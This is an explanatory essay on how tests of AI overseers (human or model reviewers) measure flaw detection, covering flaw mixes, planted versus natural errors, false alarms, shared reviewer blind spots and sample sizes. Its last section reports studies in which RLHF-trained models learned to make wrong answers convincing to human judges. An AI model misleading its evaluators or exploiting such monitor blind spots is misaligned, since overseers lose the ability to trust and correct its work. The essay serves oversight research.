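# Worst-case and representative flaws in tests of AI overseers

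## What a detection rate on known flaws measures

AI systems write code, analyses and reports faster than people can read them, so developers divide the checking between people and other AI models. An *overseer* is anyone or anything that does this checking, whether a human reviewer, a model acting as critic or monitor, or a combination. The wider research field is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the field's aim as supervision that stays reliable even after models reach roughly human-level performance.

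Anyone who relies on an overseer will want to know how often it misses flaws. Testers usually measure this by giving the overseer work with flaws they already know about and counting how many it finds. The resulting detection rate depends on both the overseer and the flaws the testers used, so the same overseer can score 85% on one test and 20% on another.

### Why testers need flaws they already know about

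Suppose a reviewer reads a long program and reports six bugs. A second person can confirm that each one is real, but the program may contain six bugs or sixty, and without the total nobody can say what fraction the reviewer missed. An answer key identifies every error in a set of sums or multiple-choice answers, but open-ended work, such as a software module, a literature review, or a medical opinion, comes with no complete list of its errors.

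One way around this is to bring in people who know more than the overseer. Bowman and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and then specialists who have not been involved until that point judge how well they did. In their first experiment, the team used the answer keys of existing multiple-choice tests in place of specialists.

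If an answer key records only "right" or "wrong", an overseer can reject a flawed solution for a mistaken reason and still be scored as correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight research therefore needs both long solutions that experts have verified as correct and flawed ones in which experts have marked the specific error. They found few datasets with both, because accurate labels of this kind take a lot of expensive expert time, so they assembled five.

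The other way to get known flaws is to insert them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors added bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. Other raters could then check whether a critique mentioned that bug. The team explains that raters without such a reference may overlook important problems that a critique leaves out, and that many unedited answers contain no severe problem to find.

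A *planted flaw* is one that a person, a program or an instructed model put into test material on purpose. A *natural error* is a flaw that a model produced while doing a task, without anyone asking for it or editing it in. Natural errors can also serve as known flaws once somebody has found them, but this biases the set toward errors that people can find. McAleese and colleagues kept a second test set of bugs that raters had caught during ordinary work, and they point out that these are typically easier for people to spot.

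### The score as a weighted average

The *flaw mix* of a test is the kinds of flaw it contains and the share of each. Two properties of a flaw matter most here. *Subtlety* is how hard the flaw is to notice, measured by how often a reference reviewer misses it. *Severity* is how much harm the flaw does if the overseer misses it. A wrong decimal place in a drug dose may be both subtle and severe, while a garbled heading is neither. Published tests sometimes confuse the two terms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints at three levels of what they call severity, but the levels are named subtle, clear and blatant and mostly grade how noticeable the error is. The blatant errors often look more harmful too, since the lowest level includes typos and the highest includes an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper.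 The three strongest AI reviewers in that study caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, and for almost every system the average detection rate rose from subtle to blatant.

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed items in which the overseer finds the flaw, and the miss rate is one minus this. To see how the mix enters, sort the flaws into groups of similar kind or subtlety, called *strata*. If stratum $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the test's flaws and the overseer detects a fraction $d_i$ of the flaws in it, the overall detection rate is

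$$D = \sum_i w_i \, d_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The $d_i$ describe the overseer. The $w_i$ describe the test, and the tester chooses them, whether or not the choice was deliberate.

Take an overseer that catches 95% of obvious flaws, 70% of moderate ones and 20% of subtle ones, and give it three tests.

| Test | Obvious (95% caught) | Moderate (70% caught) | Subtle (20% caught) | Overall detection rate |
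|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly obvious flaws | 70% of flaws | 25% | 5% | 66.5 + 17.5 + 1 = **85%** |
| Mostly subtle flaws | 10% of flaws | 30% | 60% | 9.5 + 21 + 12 = **42.5%** |
| Subtle flaws only | 0% | 0% | 100% | **20%** |

The overseer is the same in every row. In the first test, the subtle flaws contribute one percentage point to its score, so if it began to miss all of them, the score would only fall from 85% to 84%. In the third test, the same change would lower the score from 20% to zero. Testers can aim for a representative mix, which has flaws in the same proportions as a particular model's errors, or a worst-case mix, which has flaws chosen so that the overseer catches as few as possible.

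Real results break down the same way. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave AI reviewers 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors of different types. When GPT-5.4 could see the original request, it found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the cases of missing functionality. Its overall rate was 38.4%, the plain average of its five rates, because each type made up a fifth of the errors. If the test had contained only factual errors and internal inconsistencies, in equal numbers, the same per-type rates would have given about 55%.

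The tester's influence on the detection rate is sometimes easier to see. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too basic, and the models saturated the test immediately. Litvak then made harder errors, partly by deleting sentences whose absence a careful reader should notice, such as the explanation of how a study calculated its main measure. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak sampled the errors evenly across categories and says that the results should ideally be weighted by how often each kind occurs in real papers, which nobody yet knows.

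The formula assumes that the $d_i$ do not change when the $w_i$ change. That could fail if, for example, a blatant error drew attention away from a subtle one nearby. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for this using altered papers with four errors each, and found that how blatant the neighbouring errors were had no measurable effect on detection. They could not test whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because that would have required papers with one error each.

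Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. Doctors call a test's detection rate its sensitivity, and many long treated it as a fixed property of the test. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first reporting, in 1978, that sensitivity can differ between groups of patients. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) give an example in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*. The same experienced pathologists examined stomach biopsies from Portugal and Mozambique for a common bacterium, with a DNA test as the reference. They detected 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese patients (96.2%) and 63 of 95 in the Mozambican patients (66.3%), probably because the Mozambican infections were lighter and small numbers of bacteria are easy to overlook. Among patients positive on both tests,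 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only a mild infection, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. In *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) conclude that sensitivity depends on the test, the disease and the group of patients, so it has no definite value unless the group is specified. In the same way, an overseer's detection rate has no definite value unless the mix of flaws is specified.

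### False alarms

An overseer that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. To tell it apart from a good one, the tester also needs the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items that the overseer marks as flawed. An overseer that flags everything has a false-alarm rate of 100% too.

The false-alarm rate is calculated only from sound items, so replacing obvious flaws with subtle ones changes the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate. This assumes that the overseer does not adapt during the test. A human reviewer who has just seen ten very subtle bugs may well start flagging more of everything. The false-alarm rate does depend on which sound items the tester picked, since correct but unusual work probably looks more suspicious than routine work.

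The share of an overseer's flags that are false often goes by a similar name to the false-alarm rate, but unlike that rate, it depends on the flaw mix. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have a flaw, and the overseer from the table has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It raises 90 false alarms on the 900 sound items, whatever the flaws are like. On the first mix it also catches 85 flawed items, so 51% of its flags are false. On the second it catches about 42, and the false share rises to 68%, although its behaviour on sound items is unchanged. Zubeldia and colleagues use a share of flags, counted on unaltered papers only, as their "false-positive rate", which can mislead. A longer prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but the "rate" rose from about 9% to 13% because total flags fell from 131 to 69.

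Detection and false alarms tend to rise together. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Litvak also found that systems with longer lists of findings generally caught more planted errors, though Litvak could not tell how many of the extra findings were correct. A high detection rate on its own may therefore reflect skill or just a low threshold for reporting flaws. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, the reviewers rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs, so a test with only buggy designs would have scored them highly.

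The cleanest remedy is to show the overseer each item with and without the flaw. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports such a comparison for a checker that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. For the kinds that an AI judge had to catch, the checker withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But it had also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the same answers before they were altered, so withholding those again does not show that it detected the planted error. Among answers that it had let through unaltered, it withheld between 70.3% and 91.4% once the error was added, depending on the kind of error. This shows that the checker was reacting to the planted errors, which could not be concluded from the raw rate alone.

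*EngTrace* (2025) counts a defect planted in an engineering solution as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and does not flag the same step in its original form. Under this rule, four AI judges each marked at most about a third of 60 conceptual defects, such as misstated formulas, as errors.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planting flaws in a paper or program gives the tester a list of some of its flaws, but the material usually had other errors already. When an overseer correctly reports one of these, the scoring may count the report as a false alarm.

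Song acknowledges in the 2026 cross-model review study that the 150 planted errors are not an exhaustive list of the defects in the 30 items. The scoring counts any finding that matches none of them as false, even if it correctly reports a defect that was already there. The matching can also err in the overseer's favour, because a finding that points to the same line as a planted error earns credit even if it describes a different problem. Song did not audit the matches by hand.

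This distorts a false-alarm rate more when the "sound" items contain more natural errors. Suppose 20 of 100 supposedly sound items have one, and the overseer correctly flags 12 of those and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80. Its real false-alarm rate is 5%, but its scored rate is 16%. If the overseer improves and flags 18 of the 20, its scored rate rises to 22%, even though it still wrongly flags only 4 items.

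An AI judge can appear to raise a false alarm when it has found a real error that the answer key omits. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in each of a set of source passages, had models answer questions from the changed passages, and asked AI judges to check the answers against the originals. The answer key recorded only whether an answer had adopted the changed fact, but the judges were told to flag any factual error. Human reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were clearly false. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different real error, and the other three were mistakes in the key or unclear cases. The sample was small and targeted particular kinds of answer, so it shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

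Answers that a human has rated flawless may still have serious flaws, so they can't safely be used as sound items either. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, the rating was substantially lower in only 6% of cases.

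Testers can reduce the distortion by checking whether each flag identifies a real error. Zubeldia and colleagues ran every reviewer on unaltered copies of the papers, then used panels of AI models and mechanical checks of the mathematics and numbers to sort the flags into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. This way, reviewers are not penalized for finding real errors in the original papers. The sorting depends on the AI judges being right, and the study's one human check covered only the matching of flags to planted errors in a single paper. Natural errors that no reviewer flags are still not counted.

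## Representative mixes: whose errors, on which tasks, and how many

To estimate how well an overseer will perform in use, a tester needs a *representative mix*, in which each kind of error is as common as it is among the errors a specified model makes on a specified set of tasks at a specified time. The model, tasks and time define the test's *reference population*, the outputs that the test set represents. If a test set is described only as "real model errors", readers can't tell which outputs its detection rate should apply to.

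### What the names have to pin down

The errors depend heavily on the model and the tasks, and somewhat on the prompt. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models misquote or leave out values from a table in the prompt. On the same set of questions, gpt-oss-20b made this error in 5.7% of responses and Llama4-Scout in 46.5%. Qwen3-8B made it in 10.6% of responses on one set of table questions and 33.6% on a set about company finances. Its rate on the main question set was 14.0%, which rose to 17.5% when the researchers supplied the same tables in a different file format and fell to 12.5% when they told the model not to misquote anything.

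The shares of different kinds of error shift too. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compares the errors in model-written code on the ClassEval benchmark with those in code for real projects. On ClassEval, 71.8% of the errors were failed assertions, which usually means the code ran but gave a wrong result. In the real projects, attribute and type errors were much more prominent. These typically come from calling something that does not exist or passing the wrong kind of data. A code reviewer tested on the ClassEval errors would mostly face mistakes of logic, so its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles the mix in real projects. The errors also differed, though less, between projects from before and after the models' training cutoff, which is one reason to record a project's date.

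### Last year's errors and this year's overseer

Suppose a developer carefully sampled errors from last year's model and uses them to test the overseer of this year's model. Although every flaw in the set is natural, the result is an estimate for last year's model. It applies to this year's model only if the shares of the different kinds of flaw ($w_i$) and the overseer's detection rate for each kind ($d_i$) have stayed about the same, or if the changes happen to cancel out.

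This seems unlikely when the new model is much more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then check one another's solutions. To keep the comparison fair, they measured detection only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B did the checking, it rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The weaker models made more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. A developer who had tested this checker on the first model's errors would have expected it to miss about a third of the second model's errors, when it actually missed five-sixths. (The two models differ in size and maker as well as age, so this isn't a measure of one year's progress.)

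Older or weaker models' errors are not always easier to catch, though. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models as error detectors on responses from Llama 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On a fact-checking task, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 caught 54.8% of the flawed Llama 2 responses but only 11.9% of the flawed GPT-4 responses. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse on the Llama 2 responses, catching 32.6% of the flawed ones, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4. So I would not try to correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount.

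The old errors can only partly show whether the new overseer is better than the old one. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap in detection between a strong checker (GPT-4o) and a weak one (Qwen2.5-7B) narrowed as the models being checked got stronger, so an upgrade that looks large on last year's errors may be much smaller on this year's. A fresh sample of just 50 errors from the new model would be a useful check, because its margin of error is about 10 to 13 percentage points, which is easily small enough to tell 17% from 68%.

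### Checking outputs against tests and answers

The easiest way to collect natural errors is to run a model's code against tests, or to compare its final answers with a key the model has not seen. Zhou and colleagues used answer keys. Every failure counts as a flawed output, whether or not a reviewer would have noticed it, which avoids the bias of collecting only errors that someone caught.

However, an answer key misses flaws that don't affect the final answer. Of the Qwen3-8B responses in which Yang and colleagues found a table-reading error, 47% still ended in the right answer. Those make up 6.6% of all the model's responses on the main question set. The share of flawed responses that reached the right answer was 13% on one set of table questions and 66% on a set where the model only had to judge whether a table supported a claim, since a misquoted number often leaves a yes-or-no verdict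 unchanged. These figures are approximate because an AI judge found the errors. A manual check put the judge's accuracy at about 93%, so its mistakes could be sizeable relative to the 14% rate of table-reading errors.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) examined how well AI critics predicted whether real projects accepted a piece of code and whether the code later survived. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, critics trained only on benchmark coding tasks, where success meant passing unit tests, scored 0.48 and 0.45. Critics trained with real-world data scored 0.64 to 0.69. This is evidence about training and not directly about test sets, but it suggests that code that fails its unit tests is rather different from code with flaws that matter to the project.

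### Expert annotation

When there is no answer key, experts can read the responses and mark the errors. An early example is ReaLMistake, a dataset from Kamoi and colleagues' 2024 study. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students annotated 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2. One person marked the errors in each response and another verified them, which took about six minutes per response and 90 hours overall.

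The errors in ReaLMistake are natural, but the team designed the tasks to produce them. The models had to write maths problems that met a list of requirements, check every detail of a claim against evidence, or decide whether a question that might contain a factual mistake was answerable. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 in about 80%. The team also avoided tasks such as summarisation, where people disagree about what counts as an error. So the dataset represents two 2023 models on three deliberately difficult tasks with clear-cut errors. In *Mycelium*, a study of tests for made-up claims in model output, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call a benchmark "semi-natural" if its makers keep a model's genuine errors but choose conditions that make errors likely. ReaLMistake seems to fit this description. Belikova and Rykov warn that such benchmarks contain too many of the failures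 that the chosen conditions bring out.

Annotation takes much longer as the work gets harder. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to recent olympiad problems from three of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotating 200 solutions step by step took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each, 25 times as long as for ReaLMistake. An AI checker that had scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an earlier benchmark, ProcessBench, scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. ProcessBench has easier problems as well as solutions from weaker models, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the change in models.

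FindTheFlaws, the group of five datasets from Recchia and colleagues, shows how many different things "flawed solutions with expert labels" can mean.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws | Selection and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own answers | Questions chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each told to argue for both of two opposite answers | At least two experts reviewed every sentence |
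| Modified TheoremQA | 95 worked solutions, mostly in maths and science | GPT-4 put errors into expert solutions | The researchers checked and revised the errors |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions | Experts rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with flawed code | GPT-4 put subtle bugs into correct human code | Only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice |

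Only Adversarial MedQA consists of errors that a model made while simply answering the question, but the researchers picked questions that GPT-4 found difficult. In CELS, models wrote freely, but half the arguments defend an assigned wrong answer, and models probably make different mistakes when they can't choose the conclusion. The other three datasets have planted flaws, and for two of them the team looked for flaws that are hard to notice. Recchia and colleagues caution that the error types in the collection may differ from those of, for example, deceptive models. An overseer's average score over the five datasets would not estimate its detection rate for any particular population of errors.

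Experts also disagree about what the errors are. Adversarial MedQA's clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians assigned chose the answer in the official key. The researchers set these questions aside as unreliable. In the surgery part of CELS, the two reviewers agreed that 598 sentences were flawed but split on another 479, which the team left out of its scoring. I think such exclusions are reasonable if the goal is a clean answer key, but they likely make the mix easier. Competent readers often miss subtle flaws, so many of these flaws may be in the sentences that only one reviewer marked.

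Annotators' expectations can affect the labels. Partway through the medical work, the team told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set of questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model's answers then fell from 69% to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement, as a group, barely changed.

### Planting flaws that imitate natural ones

When natural errors take a lot of work to collect and label, a tester might study a modest number and then plant many more of the same kinds. The most detailed attempt at this comes from research on training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to notice and fix their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku.

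To build their error injector for multiplication, they first trained two models on correct worked solutions and read through the mistakes these models made. They sorted the mistakes into six types, such as a wrongly carried digit or one digit replaced by another, and wrote a program that inserts each type into correct solutions. They then adjusted the frequency of each type until a separate model trained on the results reached the best final accuracy. This is sensible for training, but the frequencies were not based on counts of how often models make each mistake.

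They then checked how well the injector matched the models' real errors. For each of three models, they took 100 worked solutions with a calculation error, cut each one off just before its first wrong step, and had the injector generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The model's exact error appeared among them for about 95% of the errors from Qwen2.5, 99% from Gemma 3 and 96% from Llama 3.2. This measure is generous, because an error that the injector produces only once in 3,000 tries would still appear in a batch of 10,000 about 96% of the time. High coverage shows that the planted errors include the natural ones, but not that they occur in the same proportions. They also measured how likely the injector was to produce each exact error, and found a probability above 15% in 70% of the Qwen2.5 cases but only 30% of the Gemma 3 cases.

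In the training data, a fifth of the worked solutions had one to four planted errors, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then by the correct step. The trained models recognised planted errors well but were usually much worse at recognising natural ones, which came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. Gemma 3's recognition rate on multiplication fell from 83% on planted errors to 20% on natural ones, despite the 99% coverage. Qwen2.5's rate on Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%. Its rate fell least on multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors it corrected on that task fell from 99% to 40%.

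Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. The injector picks the place and type of an error more or less at random, whereas a model's own errors occur at the steps where its calculation goes wrong, and the same model is likely to find those steps plausible when it rereads them. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error. The exact mechanism is still unknown.

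A test can draw on an almost complete list of a model's natural errors and still give the wrong detection rate. Testing Gemma 3 only on planted errors would have given a rate of 83%, but it catches only 20% of the natural ones. The gap is probably larger here than in most overseer tests. The researchers had trained these models on flaws from the same injector, so the models could learn its quirks. Each model was also checking errors from a near-copy of itself, which presumably had the same blind spots. Neither problem applies to an independent overseer that has never seen the injector's output, and we can't tell from the study how large its gap would be, or even whether planted errors would be easier for it. A tester can find out by giving the overseer natural and planted flaws of the same type and comparing the detection rates.

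In early trials, Wu and colleagues asked language models to plant realistic errors instead of writing an injector to do it. The models often announced that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. The researchers suspect that careful prompting could overcome this, but that it would take about as much work as building an injector.

### How many outputs a representative test needs

Natural errors are often rare, so a representative test needs many outputs to collect enough of them. If a share $p$ of a model's outputs are flawed and a stratum makes up a share $w$ of the flaws, then $N$ outputs contain on average $N \times p \times w$ flaws in that stratum. With 2% of outputs flawed, 10,000 outputs contain about 200 flaws, and a stratum with a 5% share has about 10 of them. By chance alone, that count could be as low as 4 or as high as 17.

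Two hundred flaws are enough for a decent overall estimate. If the overseer catches 170 of them, its detection rate is 85%, give or take about five percentage points. But if it catches 2 of the 10 flaws in the small stratum, the estimate for that stratum is 20%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 55.6%. (At a true rate of 2.5%, it would catch two or more flaws out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 55.6%, it would catch two or fewer only 2.5% of the time.) So the overseer could miss nearly all flaws of this kind or catch more than half. To narrow the interval to about ten points either way, the tester would need around 60 flaws in the stratum, which would take around 60,000 outputs.

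Catching every flaw in a small stratum isn't very reassuring either. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent flaws is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*: after $n$ flaws with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$. For 10 flaws the rule gives 30% (the exact limit is 26%). To show that the overseer misses less than 1% of the flaws in this stratum, the tester would need about 300 of them without a single miss, and therefore about 300,000 outputs.

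Labeling these 10,000 outputs would take 1,000 hours at ReaLMistake's rate of six minutes per response, or 25,000 hours at Hard2Verify's rate of two and a half hours. The labels also need to be very accurate when flaws are rare. Suppose annotators find all 200 flawed outputs but wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 sound ones as flawed. Then 98 of the 298 outputs labeled as flawed, about a third, are sound, and a good overseer will score worse for correctly not flagging them.

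These calculations also assume that the flaws are independent, which can make a dataset look larger than it is. The contract law part of CELS has 104 flawed sentences, but they come from 20 arguments about five questions. If an overseer misunderstands one of those questions, it may miss a group of related flaws. Recchia and colleagues allow for this by resampling groups of related items when they calculate confidence intervals, which generally makes the intervals wider.

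Researchers often choose tasks on which models fail, partly because rare errors take a long time to collect. ReaLMistake got about 650 flawed responses from 900 outputs and 90 hours of work. At an error rate of 2%, collecting the same number of flawed responses would have taken about 32,500 outputs and, at the same pace, 3,250 hours.

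## How review and training change which errors remain

Natural errors that somebody has already found, such as those in bug reports or code-review corrections, take little effort to collect but tend to be easier to notice. The errors that reach a user tend to be harder to notice, because reviewers have already removed the ones they noticed. The same overseer can score very differently on the two sets, even though both are natural errors from the same model.

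### Caught errors and missed errors

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, half easy to notice and half hard. A reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. A second reviewer with the same catch rates then checks the same work without knowing what the first one found.

| Errors | Easy | Hard | Second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 450 + 50 = 500 (**50%**) |
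| The 500 that the first reviewer caught | 450 | 50 | 405 + 5 = 410 (**82%**) |
| The 500 that the first reviewer missed | 50 | 450 | 45 + 45 = 90 (**18%**) |

The second reviewer catches 82% of the errors the first one caught, because 90% of those are easy, but only 18% of the errors the first one missed, because 90% of those are hard.

The size of the gap depends on how much the strata differ. Among caught errors, stratum $i$ has a share of $w_i d_i / D$, and among missed errors it has a share of $w_i(1-d_i)/(1-D)$. Weighting the second reviewer's detection rates by these shares gives

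$$D_{\text{caught}} = D + \frac{V}{D}, \qquad D_{\text{missed}} = D - \frac{V}{1-D}, \qquad V = \sum_i w_i (d_i - D)^2.$$

$V$ is the variance of the detection rate across errors. In the example it is 0.16, so each rate moves by 0.32 from 0.5. If all errors were equally hard to notice, $V$ would be zero and the selection would make no difference.

The same mathematics appears in older work on software testing. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proved that when faults differ in difficulty, two runs of the same method together miss more faults than their separate miss rates suggest. Two reviewers who each miss half the errors would together miss 25% if their misses were unrelated, but the two in the example miss 41%. An error the first reviewer missed is probably hard to find, so the second will probably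 miss it too. A third similar reviewer would catch only 45 of the remaining 410 errors, or 11%. The paper's result also holds when faults are weighted by how often they make the program fail.

The right test set depends on what the overseer will review. If it will read a model's raw output, the tester should sample outputs and look for every error in them. Testing on bug reports would overstate the overseer's ability, as would testing on the bugs in CriticGPT's second test set, which human raters had already caught. If the overseer will only see work that another reviewer has approved, the test should use errors that such a reviewer missed. A reviewer that catches 50% of the errors in raw output may catch far fewer of these. Red teams also collect missed errors, but they search for them deliberately. Missed errors are hard to collect because someone has to find them later, through a failure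 in use or a more thorough review, and the set will still lack errors that nobody ever finds.

### When reviewers share blind spots

The figures of 82% and 18% assume that reviewers miss errors independently within each group. For example, if an error is known to be hard, the first reviewer missing it does not change the chance that the second will miss it too.

If the reviewers share blind spots, this assumption fails and the two rates move further apart. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's result for a random half of the errors and judges the rest independently. It then catches 91% of the errors the first reviewer caught and 9% of those the first reviewer missed. If it always repeats the first reviewer's result, the rates are 100% and 0%. In all these cases, the second reviewer still catches 50% of all errors, so testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the problem.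 The tester has to give both reviewers the same flaws and count how many both miss.

Two different reviewers can also miss fewer errors together than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues show that this happens when the faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. For example, the first reviewer might miss half of all errors, with 90% of those misses being errors that are hard for it. If the second reviewer caught 90% of the errors that are hard for the first and 10% of those that are easy for it, it would catch 82% of the errors the first missed, and the pair would miss 9% of all errors.

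AI reviewers seem to share some blind spots. In Song's experiment, two separate reviews by the model that had written the material together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. However, that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews, which makes them harder to check.

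*Verification Mirage* (2026) has more direct evidence that a model tends to overlook its own mistakes. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from the other five, without being told which model had written each answer. The analysis adjusted for some models accepting more answers in general and for some models' errors being accepted more often by every model. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of comparable wrong answers from others would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. If a model reviews its own draft before passing it on, a second check by the same model will probably add little.

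Using a model from another company may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, while random choice would have given 33%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for the models' makers. Answering questions is a different task from reviewing, but when the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, this method marked wrong answers as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

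### Training against an overseer

Training can change the mix of flaws much as review does. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get higher predicted ratings. Errors that the raters notice lower the reward and become rarer. Training doesn't discourage the errors they miss, and may encourage those that make an answer look better. The natural mix can therefore shift toward errors that raters miss, even if the model has no intention to deceive them.

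*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with human judges. The researchers trained two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY reading dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to assess a program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers then compared the judges' verdicts with QuALITY's answer key and APPS's full set of tests.

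After the model was trained, the judges approved 65.1% of its wrong answers on QuALITY, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of its wrong programs on APPS, up from 29.6%. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60% in both cases. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't be due to the model failing on different questions. The judges also put in at least as much effort after training, using the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spending slightly more time on the trained version's programs than on the original's.

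The models barely improved at either task, but their errors changed. Before training, wrong arguments were often self-contradictory, and wrong programs often contained the mistakes people check for first. Both kinds of error became less common after training. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference between the errors of weak and strong models, but here the errors changed without the model becoming more capable.

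The human judges did not supply the rewards during training. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the judges' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation among the judges themselves. Training against one overseer thus lowered the detection rate of another overseer with similar weaknesses. Keeping an overseer out of training protects it only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from those of the overseer used in training.

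Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the gap between the reward and correctness caused the problem, rather than training in general.

However, later work casts doubt on how far the main result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to determine the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of examples. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by sounding convincing.

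Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two QuALITY setups. With roughly the original settings, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. When they used a newer model and gave it and the reward model the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the original cuts to the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern may depend on more than the missing text. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information intentionally, because real judges often can't check a long source. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they did find that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

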